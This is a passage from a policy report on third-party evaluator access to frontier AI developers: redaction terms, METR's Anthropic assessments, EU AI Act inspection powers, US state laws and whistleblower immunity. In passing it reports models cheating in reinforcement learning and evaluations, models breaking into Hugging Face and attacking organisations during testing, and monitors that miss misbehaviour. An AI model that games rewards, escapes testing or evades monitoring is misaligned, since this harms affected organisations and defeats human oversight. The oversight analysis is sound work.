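| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost as the company's own risk team uses them | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained ones; training data, monitoring records and approved researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
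| What the company supplies | Hardware and office space | Tools and computing | Devices, computing and desks, but no payment |
| What it may redact | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What it may not block | Conclusions about risk | A finding merely because it is unfavourable; an account of how redactions affected the conclusions | A statement that restrictions affected the conclusions |

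The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) compares METR's access with that of Anthropic's own risk team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But the company can require METR to remove some sensitive material, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

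These terms improve on those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required a supplier to get written approval before publishing anything and let OpenAI refuse for any reason. OpenAI now has to base its objection on confidentiality, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI objects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

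Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its position most fully in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The lab will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and judge how well they work. Its staff can request more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could learn a good deal from that list even if OpenAI redacted much of the rest.

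Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about any such model. Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluation was that some of the worst dangers arise while a model is still in internal use, so the ban covers the models that most need outside scrutiny. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report and can press the company to act, much as a bank's board can after reading a confidential examination report. However, the public cannot tell whether the committee has done so.

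The same committee makes the final decision on disputed redactions. Transluce can appeal to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and then to the committee, which Transluce describes as independent. In *State v. Pickett*, by contrast, a judge with no connection to the company would have settled a dispute over what was confidential.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally require a person to wait before taking certain work elsewhere. METR has agreements with both companies, so neither can have barred a whole organisation from working with a rival, though either could still restrict individual staff.

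### What the other two teams will do

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article (Mowshowitz, 2026), quotes the plan, under which METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run by size, which leaves less room for picking a flattering example than HireVue had when it chose a single product for its audit. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

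Goodfire's work is less like an audit. The company studies the internal calculations of AI models, and it will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work does not amount to a fourth independent check on the company's claims.

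### Talking to employees

Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also finds that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, but he welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

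Evaluators, like bank examiners, depend on staff to tell them what to ask for. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots".

Apollo's agreement allows it to speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

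Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. The evaluator can look for the gap in any monitoring records she is allowed to see. If she finds it, she can report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise she has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, she may tell readers that it declined and how that limits her conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

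The requirement for confirmation has some merit, because a casual remark can be mistaken and the company deserves a chance to correct it. The duty to inform OpenAI is harder to justify. If an engineer who isn't on the approved list thinks her managers are hiding a problem, she cannot discuss it with Apollo in confidence, and employees like her have the most to tell an evaluator.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors may ask to speak with people not on the list.

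### What Anthropic removed

The first big test of the right to disclose redactions came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. This matters because a company whose models do much of its research could improve them very quickly, perhaps faster than anyone could check that they were safe.

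Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers of its models, and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative for reaching them. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR said it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what had been redacted.

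Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since evidence that AI speeds up research is likely to include details of how Anthropic uses AI, which a rival could copy. Such details would probably also count as trade secrets. Someone worried about the pace of AI development might welcome the secrecy, because a faster rival would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so readers cannot tell how much safety motivated them, as opposed to business.

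The right to redact was also much broader than the reason for it. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, including much that would not help a competitor, such as a record of an embarrassing mistake. Outsiders have only METR's and Anthropic's word that Anthropic used the right as narrowly as it said.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement, which suggests that METR had some real freedom to publish its conclusions. According to NPR, METR's work raised concern that the leading companies are close to using AI to build more powerful AI on its own. Some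 people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

A comparison of three METR reports from 2026 suggests that a company's formal power over a report is a poor guide to how much it will remove:

| Report | What METR saw | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, June) | The model through an API, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Withhold approval; block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Requested no change that METR considered problematic |
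| Misalignment review (Anthropic, 20 October) | The internal Risk Report only | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redacted nothing |
| R&D acceleration (Anthropic, 5 November) | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the best evidence |

Anthropic could have suppressed the October review entirely but left it alone, while it made heavy cuts to the November assessment, over which it had less power. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen far more by November, on a subject where the evidence of risk is nearly the same information as the commercial secret. Reports on other subjects may need fewer cuts. For example, METR could report how often a company's monitors miss misbehaviour without telling a competitor how to train a better model.

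### What readers gain from knowing about a redaction

Take an invented company whose monitors watch its models for misbehaviour. An evaluator plants 100 incidents, and the monitors catch 90. She also finds from internal records that a third of the company's use of its models goes unmonitored. If misbehaviour is equally likely everywhere, the company would catch

0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6

or 60% of it. The company redacts the internal records because they reveal how it uses its models.

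If the evaluator may publish only what remains, her readers will see the 90 and think well of the monitoring. If she may also publish her conclusion, they will read that the company misses a large share of misbehaviour, which seems to contradict the only number in the report. If she may also say that her conclusion depends on evidence the company removed, readers can understand the apparent contradiction and know not to rely on the 90. They still have to trust her, because they can't work out the 60% or tell whether she misread the records.

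METR's November assessment relied heavily on this trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Outside experts might have read the evidence differently, but they couldn't see it.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, had warned against relying on evaluators' judgement in this way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, for three reasons:

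- Companies could learn from each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Sharing such details privately with a competitor is difficult, socially and legally.
- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards. They would share the harm if things went wrong, but they gain much less than a company's employees do from moving fast.
- Readers could tell a good evaluator from a lenient one, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

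METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show why the evidence matters. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated unusually often in these tests, so the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours with an enormous margin of error when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A reader who received only the 11-hour figure would not have known how much it depended on the way METR counted cheating.

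Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property makes complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code, but she believes a careful reader could still interpret the events about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment cannot interpret it as well as she can.

Her first reason for openness, that competitors should learn from published evidence, also conflicts with the purpose of Anthropic's redactions, which was to stop competitors from learning. The two aims are compatible only if someone can separate lessons about safety from lessons about building faster, and in November Anthropic itself decided which lessons were which.

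### Examples missing from the public report

An evaluator can also help readers by saying that unpublished evidence changed her mind. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this in their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They compared Anthropic's public report with the internal version, which contained examples withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

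They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That is useful to know even without the examples. The public report alone would have given readers too favorable a view of the monitoring, and METR corrected it in general terms without disclosing anything confidential. The review was light, and METR had arranged it before Anthropic announced its new terms. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

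### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

The essayist SE Gyges objected in mid-September, before the companies had announced their terms, that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

The first objection relies on METR's disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that by that standard METR would probably have to withdraw.

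The best evidence of METR's independence is its record of criticizing Anthropic, a company whose cooperation it needs. In May it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. It published two more critical reviews of the company in the autumn. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and depends on donations for its funding, although it acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

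Still, readers cannot tell from published criticism what METR's staff might have pursued harder if they had not known the people involved. In 2009, David Beim found similar deference among bank examiners, even though they did not need the banks' goodwill to keep their access.

Gyges has a point about staffing that the new terms do not address. Six people cannot follow everything that happens at a company that releases new models every few months. Sixty-five bank examiners at JPMorgan did not stop the London Whale's trades, though the problem was their lack of suspicion, not their number. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

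The third objection is the strongest against Amodei's comparison with banks. Congress gives bank examiners their powers, and a bank cannot withdraw those powers after a bad report. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it cannot order the company to fix anything. Unlike examiners, it can tell the public what it concluded. That may influence a company that cares about its reputation, but only as long as the company keeps letting METR in.

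Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of transparency and oversight. It expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, but the two organizations have not yet agreed on the details.

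## Laws and government agreements on access to frontier models

METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. The European Commission can order a developer to open a model for inspection. California and New York require developers to publish safety documents, but neither state gives outsiders the right to examine a model. The American and British governments test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

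### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can use them in stages:

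1. It can hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer answers questions informally.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.
4. The Commission can order changes, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the figures.

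A developer may be able to ignore a first request for information without being fined, but not a second, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

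*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access that the European Commission can ask for, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a conversation. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

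On paper, these powers exceed anything that METR or Apollo has negotiated, but the Commission may have difficulty finding experts to use them. When it appoints an expert, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous twelve months. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such agreements do not automatically exclude an organisation, but an evaluator with no recent contracts may never have worked on an unreleased frontier model.

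The Commission could rely on its own staff, but it has few. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had recommended 100 in the safety unit alone.

### How the Commission handles business secrets

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission and anyone who works for it must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts have the same duty, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

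A developer cannot refuse access by claiming a trade secret. Such claims matter later, when the Commission wants to show documents to someone else. In proceedings that could end in a fine, it can set a deadline for a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document and to supply a redacted version with a short description of every deletion. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not secret. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week.

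The accused developer sees redacted copies of other companies' documents, but its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions if they promise not to share them. American protective orders work in much the same way. The GDPR rulings give no such right to a person scored by a credit agency, so a developer facing a fine can test the evidence more thoroughly than that person can.

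These rules protect companies and their right to defend themselves, but they do not require the Commission to publish what its inspectors find. As with bank examinations, the public might learn of a serious problem only when the Commission restricts a model or imposes a fine.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign that month. Developers that do not sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

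Signatories promise to let qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Adequate access can include the model's internal calculations, output probabilities, raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

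The Code gives these as examples and does not specify which of them an evaluator must get for a particular test. A developer could offer raw reasoning but withhold internal calculations, then argue that this was "appropriate" for its model. A developer could also abuse the second exception by offering terms so poor that nobody accepts them. The AI Office would have to judge whether the developer's efforts were reasonable.

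The Office has begun to define who counts as a qualified evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A public score would help readers judge an evaluator, but they still would not know what the evaluator's contract allowed them to publish.

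Developers that sign the Code must also report to the AI Office how they assess and reduce risks. The Office will treat this information as confidential under Article 78, according to the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code.

### The first requests

According to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. So a regulator can now ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the contract terms that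 their evaluators are not allowed to disclose.

Over the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. After these incidents, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

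Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission will not be able to use its strongest powers on a model until the developer places it on the market. Apollo argued for embedded evaluators on the grounds that some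 of the worst dangers arise before then.

Several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers have asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including evaluations and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

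### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires developers to describe what they do. New York's RAISE Act originally differed, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. They did so in early 2026, and the amended Act closely follows California's law.

| Subject | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
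|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments | Largely the same |
| What they may redact | Whatever they need to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Largely the same |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
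| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required a yearly independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

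A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The hypothetical company in the previous section, which removed the evidence that a third of its AI use went unmonitored, might write under SB 53 that it had "removed details of internal deployment to protect trade secrets". Readers learned more from METR's notice about Anthropic's redactions, because METR had seen the redacted evidence and could say how much it mattered.

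California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and it exempts those summaries from public records requests. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the state lacks the power to run its own tests, which Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission, so it would probably need a whistleblower or a lawsuit to discover a false statement.

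Illinois may have gone further. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that an Illinois AI safety law covers model development. It also mentions yearly third-party audits among the ways American states indirectly supervise that development. Congress could still override state laws. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

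### Testing agreements with governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the agency was called the AI Safety Institute, and gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Five developers had signed by May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar agreements, and neither agency has the legal power to demand a model.

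The agencies' announcements of such agreements have given little detail about confidentiality, but general law provides some protection. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret commits a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when a company customarily keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. CAISI will therefore probably refuse a journalist's request for a developer's unpublished test data.

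The US and UK AI Safety Institutes have published test results despite their confidential agreements with developers. In late 2024 they released joint reports on their pre-launch tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But readers cannot check whether the developer could have blocked a report, or whether the institutes agreed to leave out any findings.

The EU code's drafters praised the British institute for recruiting leading experts from AI companies, even though it has no regulation to enforce. Developers may cooperate because they find its expertise useful, but they can stop if its findings become inconvenient.

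### The secret White House framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a more formal system of voluntary reviews in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

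The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The detailed terms are in a framework that the administration finished on 1 August and showed to selected companies, but did not publish.

Some of this secrecy can reasonably be justified. If the government published its hacking tests, attackers could learn from them, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. Developers may also share more about an unreleased model if they know rivals will not see the information. Even Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that details useful for a cyberattack should stay classified.

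But Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the government is also withholding its evaluation criteria, the identity of the trusted partners and the names of the companies it invited. None of that information would help anyone break into a computer. He argues that without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits or because its developer had political friends, and would have the same doubts if it failed.

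In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview, so they may have to prepare for a review whose rules their largest competitors have read. This argument is especially strong because it concerns fairness between companies, which commercial confidentiality is supposed to protect.

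The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another problem. The NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. Publication alone would not solve this. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities, and because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on AI developers for money. Their checks would add a second opinion while keeping the tests secret. The article also recommends public criteria for trusted partners.

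When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments, it cited a White House accord on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. OpenAI still set the redaction rules in its own agreements with the evaluators, so it has a large say over what the public learns.

### When the government has to pay for a secret

If the US government forces developers to disclose more, it may have to pay them, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide case from the first section, disclosure could be a taking only for data that Monsanto had submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto lost its claim for later data because it had advance notice of the new terms, and for earlier data because the law then made no specific promise of confidentiality.

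Monsanto also objected to the agency's use of one company's data to assess a competitor's application, which saved the competitor the cost of repeating the tests. For the data from 1972 to 1978, the Court held that this use could be a taking too. Monsanto had to claim compensation afterwards and could not stop the programme in advance.

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a description of its training method under a promise of confidentiality, and the government later gives that description to a rival. The developer would have a strong claim for payment. If Congress instead passed a law making all safety test results submitted from 2028 public, developers would know the terms before they submitted anything, as Monsanto did after 1978.

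In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court treated permission to sell a pesticide as a valuable government benefit, which the company received in exchange for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisins, because selling ordinary farm produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return. A developer would argue that an AI model is like raisins, since nobody needs a federal licence to release one. The government would reply that a model that can break into computers is more like a pesticide. Advance notice helps the government, but it may not be enough unless the courts accept that comparison.

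SB 53 largely avoids this problem by letting developers redact trade secrets. A law that required developers to admit evaluators bound to secrecy would largely avoid it too. A developer might still object to the intrusion, but would have more difficulty showing that it had lost a trade secret.

### Reporting a suspected crime to an official

An employee or evaluator who discovers wrongdoing does not always have to wait for a regulator to ask. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code, which Congress added in 2016, a person is immune from liability under trade secret law if she discloses a secret:

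- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer, and
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that cover trade secrets, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that sues someone it failed to notify cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person.

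An evaluator who discovers that a developer has lied about catastrophic risk could use this immunity to take the evidence to California's attorney general, because such a lie may violate SB 53. The evaluator in the earlier example, who found that a model could guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, has a weaker claim to this immunity because a model's ability to do something dangerous is not in itself a violation of law.

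The immunity may also not protect an employee who confides in an evaluator. METR and Apollo are private organisations, so their staff are not government officials and are not normally the employee's lawyers. An engineer who told Apollo about a concealed incident could argue that she was indirectly reporting it to the government, but she would have to show that this was her only purpose. That would be difficult if she had just wanted Apollo to mention the incident in its assessment.

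The statute also does not mention breach of contract claims. A company could drop its trade secret claim and sue over the NDA instead, although a judge might refuse to enforce a contract that punished someone for reporting a crime.

SB 53 protects some employees more broadly. Staff who manage the risk of serious incidents may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. But this protection does not cover outside evaluators or disclosures to them.

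The AI Office has opened its own channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. An American engineer who used it to disclose a trade secret would be telling a European official, but the American immunity provision mentions only federal, state and local officials.

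## Proposed terms for evaluator access, compared with the earlier record

Several groups have proposed standard terms for contracts between AI developers and evaluators. The most detailed plan is *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them would gain from the access they recommend. RUSI developed its framework with Google's support, in workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. It found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. Courts, regulators and private auditors have already tried versions of many of the proposed terms.

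### Who decides what is confidential

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each contract define in advance what an auditor may examine, how the auditor may use and store it, and when the company may restrict access. It also proposes that companies use standard terms, so that none can shop around for a lenient auditor.

RUSI's framework could help in drafting these terms, because it rates each kind of access by the harm it could do. The ability to change a model's weights ranks as the most dangerous. Test results rank among the least dangerous overall, but RUSI rates the risk of accidental exposure as high, since they can reveal a model's known weaknesses. A contract based on such ratings could require a company to name the harm it fears from each passage it wants removed, instead of letting it remove anything non-public.

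The protective order in *State v. Pickett* similarly required the code's owner to justify a disputed confidentiality label to a judge. But Pickett's lawyers had good reason to challenge a label, whereas an evaluator who wants to keep her access may let a doubtful one pass. Trade secrecy is also the wrong test for some of this material. A way around a model's safeguards may have little commercial value, yet an evaluator should not publish it before the developer has fixed the flaw.

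### Which conclusions a company may not block

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting a company correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to draft conclusions at set points. The final record would include the company's objections where appropriate, but the auditor would decide on the conclusions. Pymetrics accepted much the same terms in 2020, when it kept only the right to remove proprietary information. However, a conclusion about a frontier developer can itself be commercially valuable, whereas a rival could do little with the finding that pymetrics' code applied the four-fifths rule correctly.

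METR's November assessment shows that a developer may accept the bargain even so. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of how fast its models are improving, a number competitors would like to know. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement was 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

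### Announcing and explaining redactions

*Frontier AI Auditing* would require reports to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. The public would get a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. California's SB 53 already requires developers to describe what they redact from their own safety documents.

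A description of what was deleted from a report may not reveal that the public summary is misleading. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

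The public sentence was defensible, because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader could reasonably have taken the sentence to mean 1.3, and there was no blacked-out passage to suggest otherwise. A rule on redactions should therefore also let the evaluator comment on any summary the company publishes in place of the original.

### When secrecy ends

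RUSI recommends that access expire automatically and that contracts require evaluators to destroy data. These measures protect the developer, but they do not set a date after which evaluators may publish.

The pymetrics contract ended its duty of confidentiality after three years. A fixed term suits a hiring tool better than a frontier model. Three years after an evaluation, few people will still use the model, so a warning about it will come too late, while details of how the company trained it may still help a rival. Tying the date to an event would make more sense. For example, evaluators could be allowed to publish a flaw in a safeguard once the developer fixes it, and a test result once the model goes on sale.

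Destroying data also conflicts with the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors document their work well enough for someone else to reproduce it. The *Pickett* order required experts to return or destroy the code within 60 days, which leaves little to check for anyone who later doubts their review. An evaluator could satisfy both demands if a regulator or another trusted body kept a sealed copy of her records.

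### Who settles a dispute

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends quick escalation and independent mediation for disputes about access, and suggests arbitration for disputes about findings. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, which could set standards and withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

A neutral referee would do roughly what a judge does under a protective order, or what a European data protection authority does when it weighs a trade secret claim in private. But the law gives judges and authorities their powers, while a private referee has only the powers that both sides agree to in a contract, which a company can refuse to sign.

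Anthropic currently decides what to redact, and outsiders have little recourse. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to the company about METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

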